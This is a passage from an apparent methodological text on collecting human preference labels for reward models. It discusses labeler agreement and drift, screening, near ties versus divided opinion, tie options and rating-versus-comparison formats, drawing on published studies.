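Discussion can still produce better labels. To test whether what people learn from it carries over to new items, a designer can have them discuss one set and then judge another separately. Jin, Jang and colleagues (2022) did this in *Shedding New Light on the Language of the Dark Web* with ten labelers from a company that analyzes cyber threats. The labelers sorted web pages into ten topics, such as drugs, hacking and cryptocurrency. In each of three training rounds, all ten labeled the same 50 new pages. After each round they discussed their disagreements, and the researchers revised the guidelines.

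Fleiss' kappa rose from 0.67 to 0.72 and then to 0.88. Each round used new pages, so labelers weren't just repeating answers they had settled on together. But the study can't separate the effects of discussion, better guidelines, and practice. With only 50 pages per round, an easier batch could also explain part of the rise.

Jin and colleagues report an agreement of 0.88 for their dataset of 10,000 pages, but that figure comes from the last 50 training pages. After training, only one person labeled each page, so the procedure could not have revealed a later decline in agreement.

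Discussion is also better suited to settling topic labels than preferences. A page about laundering Bitcoin could reasonably go under finance or cryptocurrency, so the group only needs a convention. Jin and colleagues' guidelines put it under cryptocurrency, which overrides nobody's values. A group discussing whether an email to a landlord should be friendly or blunt may reach a convention just as easily, but it may reflect who argued best.

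### Labeler drift

Labelers' standards can shift as they gain experience or as new people join, a problem that Stiennon and colleagues call labeler drift. Measuring agreement between labelers may not reveal it, because if everyone gradually becomes less tolerant of friendly emails, they can agree as often as before while the meaning of their labels changes.

To look for drift, the team had labelers compare summaries from an early model with human-written ones in most batches. How often labelers preferred each kind stayed fairly constant apart from random variation. This is a sensible check, but it misses small changes. With 200 such comparisons per batch and a true preference rate of 60%, two batches could differ by almost 10 points by chance. The check would also miss two labelers drifting in opposite directions, or a change in taste that affected both kinds of summary equally.

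Scores probably drift more than comparisons. Ziegler and colleagues earlier asked for ratings from 1 to 10 and found that labelers adjusted their scores as the model's output changed. An email that gets an 8 among weak responses may get a 6 once most responses are good. A labeler who has become stricter will often be stricter about both responses in a comparison, so the choice may stay the same.

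The researchers' standards can drift too. Ouyang and colleagues changed their instructions during the project as they better understood what they wanted to measure. If researchers judge new items by a new standard, labeler-researcher agreement can fall even though the labelers haven't changed. Having both groups periodically relabel a fixed set of comparisons would show which group's standards had changed.

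### OpenAI's labelers in 2019 and 2020

Ziegler and colleagues had labelers choose the best of four texts, which were either continuations of a story, judged by how positive they were, or summaries of a Reddit post. Two of the researchers later labeled 100 items for each task to check the labels. The 2020 project also used Reddit summaries but had labelers choose between two. The kappas below assume that people choose each position equally often, so chance agreement is 25% with four options and 50% with two.

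| Who agrees | 2019, story continuations | 2019, summaries | 2020, summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labeler and researcher | 44%; kappa 0.25 | 38%; kappa 0.17 | 77%; kappa 0.54 |
| Two researchers | 62%; kappa 0.49 | 61%; kappa 0.48 | 73%; kappa 0.46 |
| Two labelers | 38%; kappa 0.17 | 46%; kappa 0.28 | 72%; kappa 0.44 |

(The main text of the 2019 paper gives 38% and 46% as the agreement between researchers and labelers. The detailed results in its appendix, which the table follows, show that these are the rates between labelers.)

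For summaries, agreement between researchers appears to improve from 61% to 73%, but kappa hardly changes, so by this measure the researchers found the two tasks about equally hard to agree on. Kappa between labelers and researchers rose from 0.17 to 0.54, so having fewer options can't explain most of that improvement.

The 77% covers only comparisons between summaries from one model, the kind the researchers had labeled most often. Across the whole training set, Stiennon and colleagues estimate that labelers agreed with researchers 73% of the time (a kappa of 0.46), which is still far above the 2019 result.

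Better training probably explains some of the improvement, though much else changed at the same time. The 2019 instructions for summaries were a few lines long, with about 100 example comparisons. The 2020 team wrote more detailed instructions, managed labelers directly and dismissed the weakest. It had labelers write down what each summary seemed to mean before they saw the original post, which exposed ambiguities they might otherwise have missed. It also used different models, kept summaries short and, when calculating agreement, left out comparisons where the labeler or researcher had no preference. Nobody ran the new procedure with one of these changes removed, so you can't tell how much each contributed.

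The 2019 labels also show what can happen when quality control fails. The model that OpenAI trained on 60,000 of them learned to copy whole sentences from the posts it summarized, and labelers preferred its summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time. The instructions penalized inaccuracy but not copying, so labelers may just have been following them. Ziegler and colleagues also suspect that some labelers checked mainly for copying because it was a quick way to confirm that a summary was accurate. If many labelers used this shortcut, that would be consistent with the table, which shows that they agreed with each other on summaries more than they agreed with the researchers, though the gap is small enough to be chance.

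OpenAI collected labels while it trained the model, which left less time to catch poor labelers. Their choices could have affected training before Scale identified the problem. The researchers planned to collect labels in batches in future, and the 2020 team did so.

In a 2020 study, labelers agreed with researchers on 77% of pairs (±2 points), while researchers agreed with each other on 73% (±4 points). This could happen if labelers apply the common standard more reliably than researchers do. If errors are independent, these rates imply that researchers are right about 84% of the time and labelers about 90%, so two labelers should agree on 82% of pairs. They actually agreed on 72% of the training data and 73% of the main evaluations. Those figures cover different pairs from the researcher comparisons, but the lower agreement and the margins of error make chance a more likely explanation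 for the gap than greater labeler reliability.

Taking the most common choice of three labelers also raised agreement with the researchers, from 72% to 77% on training comparisons that enough people had labeled. However, the team usually collected only one label per comparison so that it could cover more pairs.

### Higher agreement without screening

In the InstructGPT study, screened labelers agreed with each other less often than unscreened ones. Ouyang and colleagues reported 72.6 ± 1.5% agreement among labelers who passed their screening test and 77.3 ± 1.3% among a separate group hired from the same suppliers without the test. These rates correspond to kappas of about 0.45 and 0.55. Sampling error alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

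Ouyang and colleagues don't say whether both groups labeled the same items where they report the two rates, and this is the most important question in comparing the rates. Only the screened group labeled training data, and it labeled evaluation data too. If its 72.6% includes training comparisons, the screened labelers may have judged closer pairs. They would also have worked partly under the priority order for training data, which put helpfulness first.

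If the items were the same, the screening could have lowered agreement. The researchers looked for people who were alert to sensitive content and could cover different topics and cultural groups. Such people may notice more problems in a response and disagree about how serious they are. Alternatively, the unscreened labelers may have agreed more because they relied on something easy to see, such as length, or because they happened to have similar tastes.

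The published figures give no reason to prefer one of these explanations over another. Overall, the two groups preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate. To test the effect of screening, a designer would have both groups label the same pairs under the same instructions, then compare each group's labels with the researchers' labels and with the other group's.

### Removing inconsistent labelers

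To reduce noise, designers can also remove unreliable labelers after labeling has finished, but this can change the majority verdict. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) studied the PluriHarms dataset, in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. Removing the raters who were most inconsistent across similar prompts flipped the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts.

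The flips happened because inconsistent labelers were also more lenient. The more consistent half of labelers gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on average than the rest. This is the gap between the two halves, though Ghafouri and colleagues' abstract describes it as the shift that filtering causes. Removing the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only half as much, about 6.6 points.

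Some of the inconsistent ratings look like real errors, and a protocol designer has good reason to distrust them. One person, for example, gave the maximum harm rating to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and a zero to a differently worded request for much the same thing.

To measure how common inconsistency was, Ghafouri and colleagues counted any gap of at least 15 points between a labeler's ratings of similar prompts. But they judged that in four of their seven pairs, one prompt really was more harmful than the other, so a careful labeler should have rated them differently. A labeler who gives 95 to anything that sounds dangerous would never show such a gap. If the filter used a similar measure, it would favor labelers who are strict about everything over those who make distinctions, which could partly explain why consistent labelers seemed harsher.

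This problem would be hard to avoid by screening people in advance, because demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained almost none of the differences in consistency. Ghafouri and colleagues add that people who pass attention checks can still be inconsistent, so known-answer questions wouldn't catch all inconsistent labelers.

These labelers rated single prompts rather than comparing responses, and filtering might flip fewer majority labels in a preference dataset. The result still gives designers a reason to compare the majority labels before and after removing labelers. If many labels flip in the same direction, designers should read the affected items to see whether the filter removed careless labelers or those with a more lenient view of harm.

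## Close pairs, ties and divided opinion

People agree less when the responses are close in quality, so a designer can change the agreement rate by choosing closer or more distinct pairs, without changing the labelers or the guidelines. The designer also has to decide what labelers should do when neither response seems better.

Suppose a user asks for a toast for her sister's wedding, and ten labelers compare pairs of responses. In one pair, both toasts are sentimental and differ by only a few words, so the pair is a near tie. In another, one toast is sentimental and the other is a string of jokes about the groom. Labelers are divided on this pair, because five love the jokes and five think they would ruin the evening. If labelers have to pick one toast, both pairs can produce a 5–5 split, but the split reflects a difference in taste only in the divided pair.

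### Agreement and the quality gap

The simple formula for agreement gave each labeler the same chance p of picking the better response on every pair. The Bradley-Terry model, a standard model of paired contests, instead lets p depend on the gap d in quality between the two responses:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

Reward models use this equation with the difference in scores in place of d. Putting p into the earlier formula, p² + (1 − p)², gives the agreement rates in the last column.

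| Quality gap | Chance of picking the better response | Agreement between two labelers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 73% | 61% |
| 2 | 88% | 79% |
| 3 | 95% | 91% |

Agreement rises slowly at first, because for a small gap d it is roughly 1/2 + d²/8. Agreement on close pairs can therefore be near chance even when most labelers pick the better response. At a gap of 0.5, for example, 62% pick it, but agreement is only 53%.

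The gap measures the difference in quality relative to how erratic the labelers are, so more careful labelers have the same effect in the formula as clearer pairs. You can't tell from an agreement rate alone whether a project has careful labelers or clear pairs.

Overall agreement depends heavily on how many of the pairs are near ties. Suppose labelers agree on 50% of near ties and 91% of clear pairs. If near ties make up 20% of the data, overall agreement is 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 91% = 82.8%. If they make up half the data, it is 70.5%. Kappa doesn't correct for this, because labelers still choose A and B equally often. It falls from 0.66 to 0.41, and a designer who saw only those two values might retrain labelers whose behavior hadn't changed.

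### Agreement between close and distant systems

The agreement rates that Stiennon and colleagues reported in 2020 fit this pattern. Researchers agreed with each other on 65% of the hardest pairs, which compared two summaries from the same trained model, and on 80% of the easiest, which compared an earlier model's summary with a human-written one. If every pair of a given kind had the same gap, these rates would correspond to gaps of about 1.2 and 2.1. The 65% is probably a little high for such close pairs, because the team left out comparisons on which either researcher was indifferent.

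Labelers' agreement with researchers varied more widely, from about 65% for the least proficient labelers on the hardest pairs to about 85% for the most proficient labelers on the easiest. The 20-point gap therefore reflects differences in labeler proficiency as well as in the difficulty of the pairs.

In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026), five experts ranked research reports from six AI systems, three at a time. Two experts judged each comparison and could call ties. They gave the same verdict on 55.3% of pairs from the two best systems, which were close in quality, and on 73.1% of pairs from the best and worst systems. For groups of three systems, the rates were 57.0% for the best three and 64.1% for a high, a middling and a low performer.

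The effect is in the direction the model predicts, but its size is uncertain. The study covered 600 pairs of reports and 15 possible pairings of systems, which gives about 40 comparisons per pairing if the team spread them evenly, so the 18-point gap could be partly chance. Hwang and colleagues also used the experts' own rankings to decide which systems were far apart, so a pairing on which experts happened to agree was more likely to look far apart. Still, the result fits the pattern in *GDPval*, where graders agreed most about the weaker models.

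A difference between two models doesn't guarantee a difference between two responses. In *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied three sets of votes from Chatbot Arena, in which 30% to 40% of the votes were draws. In the largest set, with 106,000 votes, models with similar ratings drew barely more often than models with different ratings. Draws were slightly less common only in the tenth of contests with the widest rating gaps. The prompt had more effect on how often votes were draws. GPT-4.1 rated a sample of 3,000 prompts for difficulty and subjectivity, and draws were 37% more likely on the easiest prompts and 35% more likely on the least subjective.

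This is evidence against using model ratings to find close pairs, but not against the quality-gap model itself. A rating averages over thousands of prompts. If someone asks for the capital of France, a strong model and a weak one will both say Paris, so their responses are equally good even though their ratings differ. A designer who wants fewer near ties should therefore remove trivial prompts as well as choose unequal models.

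Open-ended prompts can produce near ties too. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected responses from 25 models to 100 open-ended prompts and used an automatic measure to score how similar the responses were in meaning. Average similarity between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, whereas responses to unrelated prompts scored between 0.1 and 0.2. When asked for a metaphor about time, the models mostly compared it to a river or a weaver. Two Qwen models wrote exactly the same motto for a self-help page.

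Responses with similar wording can differ in quality, as when two nearly identical answers about headaches name different drugs. Labelers can also rate two responses about the same when their substance differs. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, an AI system picked 15 of each participant's 100 candidate pairs, favoring those with the largest differences in substance. Participants still called the responses about the same in 148 of the 821 judgments that passed quality checks, or 18%.

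### Telling a tie from a divided pair

Forced choices can't distinguish between the two pairs of wedding toasts, because people split evenly on both, and a hundred more choices would only confirm that.

Asking the same labelers to judge the same pair again would show whether they disagreed because the options were close or because their preferences differ. Someone who guessed between two near-identical wedding toasts will repeat their choice about half the time, while someone who rejected a toast because they hate jokes at weddings will nearly always reject it again. So low agreement between labelers combined with high consistency within each labeler points to stable differences in preference.

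In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people did a task related to preference labeling, rating how similar two responses were on a five-point scale. Krippendorff's alpha between labelers was 0.373 for overall similarity and 0.329 for similarity of meaning. When labelers saw a pair again with the responses in reverse order, their ratings moved by an average of only 0.21 to 0.33 points, so each person seems to have had a steady idea of what counts as similar. Two labelers' ratings were within one point of each other about 80% of the time, so they differed less than the low alphas suggest.

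Another method is to show people the opposing judgment and ask whether they stand by their own. Hwang and colleagues did this for 151 cases in which an expert and an AI judge disagreed about whether a passage was relevant. Experts could keep their answer, switch, or call the difference subjective. They kept their answer about 15% to 17% of the time. On questions near their field they often switched, but on questions they had written about their own research they were more likely to call the difference subjective. Experts who switched may have recognized a mistake, or they may have deferred to a confident explanation from the AI.

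### What divides labelers

In *Diverging Preferences*, the most detailed study of divided pairs, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) obtained the individual labels behind two public datasets, MultiPref (10,000 pairs, four labelers per pair) and HelpSteer2 (12,000 pairs, three to five labelers per pair). They counted a pair as diverging if labelers preferred opposite responses and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs diverged. Labelers had strong preferences in both directions on 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs.

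The researchers then read samples of diverging pairs and sorted the apparent causes into ten categories. A pair could have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Apparent cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt open to different readings | 20% | 22% |
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
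| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |
| One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Both responses refuse in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Factual or other errors | 14% | 24% |

Differences in response length were the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets. In one pair, a user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, and the responses had 356 and 53 words. The causes of disagreement also depend on the prompts. Some of MultiPref's prompts came from Anthropic's harmlessness data, which probably explains why refusals divided its labelers much more often than those in the other dataset.

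Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects individual preferences rather than mistakes. Their examples make it plausible that preferences play a large part, but their percentages are weaker evidence than they look, because the researchers inferred causes from the responses instead of asking the labelers. If one response is seven times as long as the other, length seems an obvious reason for a split, but labelers may also agree on many pairs with equally large differences in length. Unless those pairs are sorted in the same way, we can't tell whether length makes a split more likely. The researchers also agreed only moderately with each other about the causes, with kappas of 0.59 and 0.58 for exact matches.

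Ordinary mistakes could also produce many divided pairs. Suppose four labelers want the same thing, and each picks the better response 84% of the time. The chance that all four agree is 0.84⁴ + 0.16⁴, or about 50%, so about half of all pairs would have at least one dissenter. Strong preferences on both sides are better evidence of a real division, though the repeat test in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* showed that people sometimes reverse those too.

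The experts in Hwang and colleagues' study ranked reports and also scored each one on separate qualities, so their rankings show differences in priorities more directly. One expert's overall preferences most closely followed their scores for relevance and coverage. Another gave much more weight to whether citations supported the claims. Two such experts could agree about every strength and weakness of two reports and still rank them in opposite orders.

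### How reward models treat divided pairs

A reward model should score the two wedding toasts similarly in each pair, because labelers split evenly on both pairs. Zhang and colleagues found that standard reward models don't behave this way. One model, trained on HelpSteer2's combined scores, gave the higher-scoring response an average lead of 1.57 on pairs where labelers agreed and 0.86 where most saw a tie. Where labelers had strong preferences in opposite directions, the average lead was 1.34, closer to the lead for agreement than to the lead for ties.

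Models fail to reflect divided opinion partly because majority voting removes minority labels before training. But models trained on every individual label had much the same problem. They probably learn general patterns, such as that more detailed answers usually win, and apply them to new pairs whether or not people would disagree about them.

Even a perfect score of this kind would be ambiguous, because with one number per response, a small lead could mean either that both toasts are equally good or that people are split about the jokes. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained models to predict both the average reward for each response and how much that reward varies between people. They treated a difference in reward of less than 0.5 as a tie, from 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and above 1.5 as a strong one.

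Suppose the average difference is zero for both pairs and individual differences follow a bell curve. If the standard deviation (the typical spread between people) is 0.5 for the near-identical toasts, the model predicts that 68% of labelers will call a tie and fewer than 1% will have a strong preference. If it is 2 for the sentimental toast against the jokes, the model predicts that only 20% will call a tie and 45% will have a strong preference, split evenly between the two toasts.

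The improvement in practice was modest. The researchers tested how well each model distinguished pairs with strongly opposed preferences from pairs on which labelers agreed. On their measure, random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. The standard models they trained scored 0.44 to 0.49, slightly worse than guessing. Models that predicted both the average and the variation scored 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2, and they predicted which response people chose as well as the standard models did.

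AI judges also often pick a winner when human labelers are divided. In the same study, an AI judge picked a winner in 76% of MultiPref's strongly divided pairs and 73% of pairs where labelers agreed on a winner, compared with 43% of pairs they agreed were ties. Jiang and colleagues later found a similar weakness in a wider set of reward models and AI judges, whose scores matched human ratings less well when responses were similar in quality and individual tastes differed.

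### What designers can do about close pairs

A designer has five main options, and can combine several of them.

| Option | Effect on measured agreement | What the data lose |
|---|---|---|
| Force a choice | About 50% on near ties and evenly divided pairs | Whether labelers were indifferent |
| Allow ties | Rises on near ties only if most labelers use the option | Slight leanings |
| Record uncertainty | None, if labelers still have to choose | Nothing, but labeling takes longer |
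| Drop close pairs | Rises | Slight leanings and possibly minority views |
| Collect more labels per pair | No change on average, but a more precise estimate | Coverage, because the budget stretches to fewer pairs |

Forcing a choice makes sense when slight preferences matter and the designer will combine many labels. With a gap of 0.5, the better response wins 62% of the votes, a lead that would disappear if everyone called a tie. But each label on a close pair is nearly a guess, and the designer can't tell which labels those are.

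**Allowing ties** can lower agreement on exactly the pairs it is meant for. Suppose each labeler calls a near tie with probability t and otherwise guesses between A and B. Counting only identical labels as agreement, two labelers agree with probability:

t² + (1 − t)² / 2

If no labelers use the tie option, two labelers agree on 50% of near ties. If half of them use it, agreement falls to 37.5%, because one labeler often marks a tie where the other guesses a winner. Agreement rises above 50% only when more than two thirds of labelers use the option. An instruction to use ties sparingly may therefore give the lowest agreement, while an instruction to use them whenever the responses are equally good could raise it.

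The way ties are scored can change the reported agreement rate considerably. Hwang and colleagues' experts agreed on 55.0% of pairs when a tie against a preference counted as a disagreement. The paper reports 82.9% agreement when such cases get half credit. But half credit for every disagreement would raise the rate only to 77.5%, so these cases must have received more than half credit. If they received full credit, one expert called a tie and the other chose a side on 27.9% of pairs, and the experts chose opposite sides on 17.1%. Most of their disagreements would then be about whether there was a difference worth recording.

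Ties can be more reliable than this. In *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026), three people labeled 100 pairs using four labels, two of which were kinds of tie. All three chose the same label for 70 pairs, and each chose a different label for only five, giving a Fleiss' kappa of 0.71. They judged each pair on four set criteria, which probably made it clearer when two items were equal.

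A tie label can also hide the reason for the tie. Two answers about the capital of France can tie because both are correct or because both are wrong. Separate labels for "both good" and "both poor" preserve that difference, but labelers who agree on a tie can then disagree about which kind it is.

**Recording uncertainty** lets labelers make a choice and say how sure they are. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *VeriTrail*, had five people check claims from AI-written answers against news articles and mark any label they were unsure about. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.68 on the 56% of claims where nobody was unsure and 0.38 on the rest. They cite an earlier fact-checking study with a similar gap, 0.55 against 0.21. People seem to know when a judgment is hard, at least when checking facts.

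Asking labelers how uncertain they are would identify near ties but miss pairs that divide opinion. Labelers who love the jokes in a toast and those who hate them may all be completely sure of their choices. Uncertainty also differs from indifference, since a labeler can be certain that two toasts are equally good.

Labelers also use confidence scales differently. Stiennon and colleagues had labelers rate their confidence on a nine-point scale, then set a cutoff for each labeler above which they expected that person's labels to match the researchers' 80% of the time. They used only labels above the cutoff to choose between reward models, but trained on all of them because even low-confidence labels improved accuracy.

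**Dropping close pairs** is the easiest way to raise agreement, but the increase is the weakest evidence of better labeling. In the earlier example, removing every near tie would raise agreement from 70.5% to 91% with the same labelers. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* used only clear preferences to train and test its reward model, which left 291 of 821 judgments. This is defensible because participants often changed their minds about slight preferences, but the model's 72.8% accuracy applies only to the clearer cases.

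Dropping pairs because labelers disagreed is risky because it can raise agreement without making the labels more informative. If two labelers flip coins on every pair and the designer removes the pairs on which they differ, the remaining labels show 100% agreement but contain no information. The filter also removes pairs that divide people because their tastes differ, such as two jokes, as readily as pairs that are nearly identical, such as two similar toasts. HelpSteer2's public release left out pairs with high disagreement, so Zhang and colleagues had to get the missing labels from its creators to study why labelers disagreed.

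**Collecting more labels** per pair shows how divided people are, but a few labels are not enough. Suppose people split 50–50 on one pair and 80–20 on another. Four labelers would split 3–1 on the first pair 50% of the time and on the second 44% of the time, so a 3–1 result barely helps distinguish the two. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 labels per item, enough to tell these two pairs apart most of the time, but their 31,250 labels covered only 1,250 items.

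A cheaper plan is to allow ties, record the strength of each preference, and start with two labels per pair. If both labelers call a tie, or both prefer the same toast, the designer can usually stop collecting labels for that pair. If they strongly prefer different toasts, further labels will show whether one labeler made a mistake or people are divided. The designer should still calculate agreement from the first two labels on every pair, because the extra labels went to pairs on which people had disagreed.

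## Choosing between binary choices and graded scales

Labelers can pick the better response, mark how much better it is, or score each response separately. They give identical scores much less often than they make identical choices, largely because a scale with more points offers more ways to differ. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had the same people use both formats, and neither produced clearly better agreement.

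### Five formats for the same preference

A user asks for a vegetable soup recipe. Response A is clear and complete. Response B is just as well written but omits the simmering time. The table shows how a labeler who prefers A might record that preference in five formats. The last column gives the chance that two labelers who answer at random will give identical answers.

| Format | Her answer | Identical by chance |
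|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | A | 50% |
| Choice with a tie | A, where "no preference" was also an option | 33% |
| Strength of preference, six steps | A slightly better | 17% |
| Separate ratings from 1 to 5 | 4 for A, 3 for B | 4% for both ratings |
| Ranking of four responses | A, D, B, C | 4% |

A Likert scale is a set of ordered points, such as 1 to 5. *HelpSteer2-Preference* uses the term for ratings of a single response, while Lambert uses it for comparisons of two responses, so a "five-point Likert scale" can mean either.

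Designers can convert rankings and ratings into binary choices. A ranking of four responses gives six comparisons, and it can't contain a loop in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The six comparisons aren't independent, though, because a labeler who misreads one response may get three of them wrong. Ratings save work when a prompt has many responses, since five responses need five ratings but ten comparisons.

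### More points and different habits

If two labelers both think a recipe is fairly good, one may give it a 4 and the other a 5. On a scale with only "good" and "bad", they would have agreed. Lower exact agreement on the finer scale doesn't mean that the labels are worse, because they now show a small difference that the binary scale hid. Weighted kappa is a fairer measure for graded scales because it counts small disagreements less than large ones.

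People also use the same points differently. A simple model of a labeler's rating is:

rating = s × quality + b

Here b is the labeler's generosity and s is how widely they spread their ratings. Suppose recipe A has a quality of 3 and recipe B has a quality of 2. A strict labeler (s = 1, b = 0) rates them 3 and 2, while a generous one (s = 1, b = 2) rates them 5 and 4. The two labelers disagree on each recipe's rating, but both prefer A by one point. A direct comparison removes b but not s, so a labeler with s = 2 would see a gap of two points and might mark A "much better" where the others mark it "slightly better".

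Designers can also correct for these habits afterward by subtracting each labeler's average rating and dividing by the spread of their ratings. *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning* (2018) tried this on ratings of machine translations. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.23 for five-point ratings and 0.24 for direct comparisons, and the correction raised the figure for ratings to 0.28. The correction assumes that everyone rated equally good material. If one labeler got better translations than the rest, it would wrongly lower her ratings relative to theirs.

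Individuals in that study were more consistent with themselves when comparing (0.51) than when rating (0.40), though agreement between people was about the same in both formats. *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* (2020), which reviews this work, reports that after filtering, alpha between people was higher for ratings (0.51) than for comparisons (0.39). But the researchers had removed inconsistent people from the ratings and disputed items from the comparisons, so the difference may come from the filters.

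Comparisons also have a drawback, since they don't show how good either response is. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on an earlier family of models, describes safety comparisons in which labelers also recorded whether the responses were safe. Both were unsafe in 35% of cases. Without the extra label, the data for those pairs would have shown only which response labelers preferred.

### The same people using both formats

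Dsouza and Kovatchev took 720 prompts from Anthropic's 2022 preference data, each with two responses. Half came from the helpfulness data and half from the harmlessness data. The labelers were 33 students on a graduate computer science course, who had a one-hour training session. In the instructions, the researchers asked about "quality" without defining it, to leave room for personal interpretation.

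Each student judged about 40 pairs in both formats, and two students judged each pair. In one format they saw a single response and rated it from 1 to 5. In the other they saw both responses, chose A, B or neither, and said whether the better one was a little or much better. They did the two tasks at different times, with the items in a different order.

Strict agreement counts only identical labels, while soft agreement also counts cases where either labeler has no preference. To compare the formats, Dsouza and Kovatchev treated the higher-rated response as preferred and equal ratings as no preference.

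| Measure | Separate ratings | Direct comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted kappa, full scale | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Strict agreement on the preferred response | 54% | 59% |
| Soft agreement on the preferred response | 86% | 81% |
| Weighted kappa, preferred response | 0.38 | 0.40 |

The kappas in the first row measure slightly different things. Two students who both give a terrible response a 1 raise the kappa for ratings, even if they disagree about whether the other response is any better. The last row measures the same thing for both formats, and the results are almost equal. With 720 pairs, the five-point gap in strict agreement is about as large as chance could plausibly produce.

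Ratings have higher soft agreement than direct comparisons mainly because they produce more ties. Students chose "neither" in 20% of comparisons. If the kappa of 0.38 uses quadratic weights, like the study's other kappas, it implies that their ratings tied about 29% of the time. Students who answered at random in these proportions would reach soft agreement of about 75% with ratings and 68% with comparisons. Correcting the observed soft agreement for chance, as kappa does, gives 0.44 for ratings and 0.40 for comparisons, which removes most of the advantage. Soft agreement should be reported with the share of ties, because labelers who always answer "no preference" score 100%.

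This is reasonable evidence against assuming that comparisons are more reliable. But it comes from students who were given vague instructions, and detailed guidelines might help one format more than the other, for example by defining what a rating of 3 means.

### Did the format decide which pairs were hard?

Students who judged the same pair in both formats gave the same preference only 60% of the time, barely more often than two different students agreed when using the same format. Their soft agreement with themselves was 88%, so they rarely reversed a choice outright. Dsouza and Kovatchev suggest that the two formats may measure different things.

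They also looked at "ambiguous" items, on which the two students' answers differed by at least three points. These made up 9.8% of ratings and 13% of comparisons, and the two sets had an overlap score of only 0.25, where 1 means identical sets. They conclude from this that difficulty depends more on the experimental design than on the items.

That conclusion goes further than the data allow. The score would be roughly 0.11 to 0.15 if the two sets were unrelated, depending on how the researchers counted pairs with one disputed rating, so the same pairs did tend to cause disagreement in both formats. More importantly, nobody repeated a task in the same format. Two students who disagree about a recipe today might not disagree about it next week, even in the same format. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people who used an identical scale three days apart picked the same side only 68% of the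 time. Without a similar repeat test, you can't tell how much of the low overlap comes from the format and how much from ordinary inconsistency.

Dsouza and Kovatchev also combined the labels from both formats to try to settle the ambiguous pairs. Krippendorff's alpha for the preferred response stayed at 0.40. When they instead dropped the ambiguous items, weighted kappa rose to about 0.7 in both formats, but this gain is circular because they removed the items people had disagreed on.

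### Four agreement rates from one set of ratings

The students' ratings alone can support very different claims about agreement:

| What counts as agreement | Rate |
|---|---|
| Both students give a response the same rating | 36% |
| Their ratings are at most one point apart | 72% |
| Their ratings imply the same preference | 54% |
| Their ratings imply the same preference, or either implies a tie | 86% |

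Three labelers who rate the soup recipes show how this happens. The first gives A a 4 and B a 3, and the second gives A a 5 and B a 4. Their scores don't match on either recipe, but they are within a point on both, and both labelers prefer A. The third gives both recipes a 4, which matches the first labeler's score on A and is within a point on B. By the strict count, the first and third labelers disagree about which recipe is better, but by the soft count they agree.

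All four rates are correct, but each has a different chance level. The students used the five points about equally often, so random ratings would match exactly 20% of the time and fall within one point 52% of the time. A project that reports "72% agreement" on a five-point scale without saying that ratings one point apart count as agreement makes its labelers look much more reliable than they are.

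Allowing scores to be slightly off is more defensible in a quality check. For *DARC* (2026), a method for handling disagreement when choosing a model's responses, labelers scored responses from 0 to 10 and also compared them directly. On check items with a known answer, a score could be one point off and still pass. Random scoring would pass such an item at most 27% of the time, compared with 50% for a forced choice, so the graded items are harder to pass by guessing even with the allowance.

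### The case for comparisons

Many researchers prefer comparisons to ratings because some labelers give more generous scores than others. *ACUTE-EVAL* (2019) had people compare whole conversations with two chatbots and found subtle differences that separate ratings of each conversation missed. It also warns that the first systems people see affect their later ratings, which makes ratings from different papers hard to compare. *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot* (2020) adopted the method for similar reasons and reused question wordings that *ACUTE-EVAL* had chosen to maximize agreement. Choosing wordings this way is a sensible way to avoid confusing questions, but it also favors questions that are easy to agree on over ones that matter more.

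Inferring a preference from two ratings can also be less accurate than asking for it directly, because the result contains the error in both ratings. Suppose two responses truly differ by one point, and each rating has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of one point. The better response would then get the higher rating about 76% of the time. A direct comparison with only one error of that size would be right 84% of the time.

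Experiments can test whether people make smaller errors when they compare items than when they score them. In *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015), Mechanical Turk workers either scored items or compared them directly, on tasks that ranged from general knowledge to judging sounds and images. Preferences inferred from scores were wrong 17% to 42% of the time, depending on the task. The paper argues that direct comparisons can contain fewer errors because people don't compare two things by scoring each and subtracting. These results are more useful than evidence about agreement alone because they concern accuracy, but the tasks were simpler than judging a page of advice.

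However, a rating can carry more information than a binary choice. *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (2014) notes that a score out of 100 has 100 possible values, while a comparison gives a single bit. The extra values help only if labelers can use them reliably, and few could explain why a recipe deserves 73 instead of 74.

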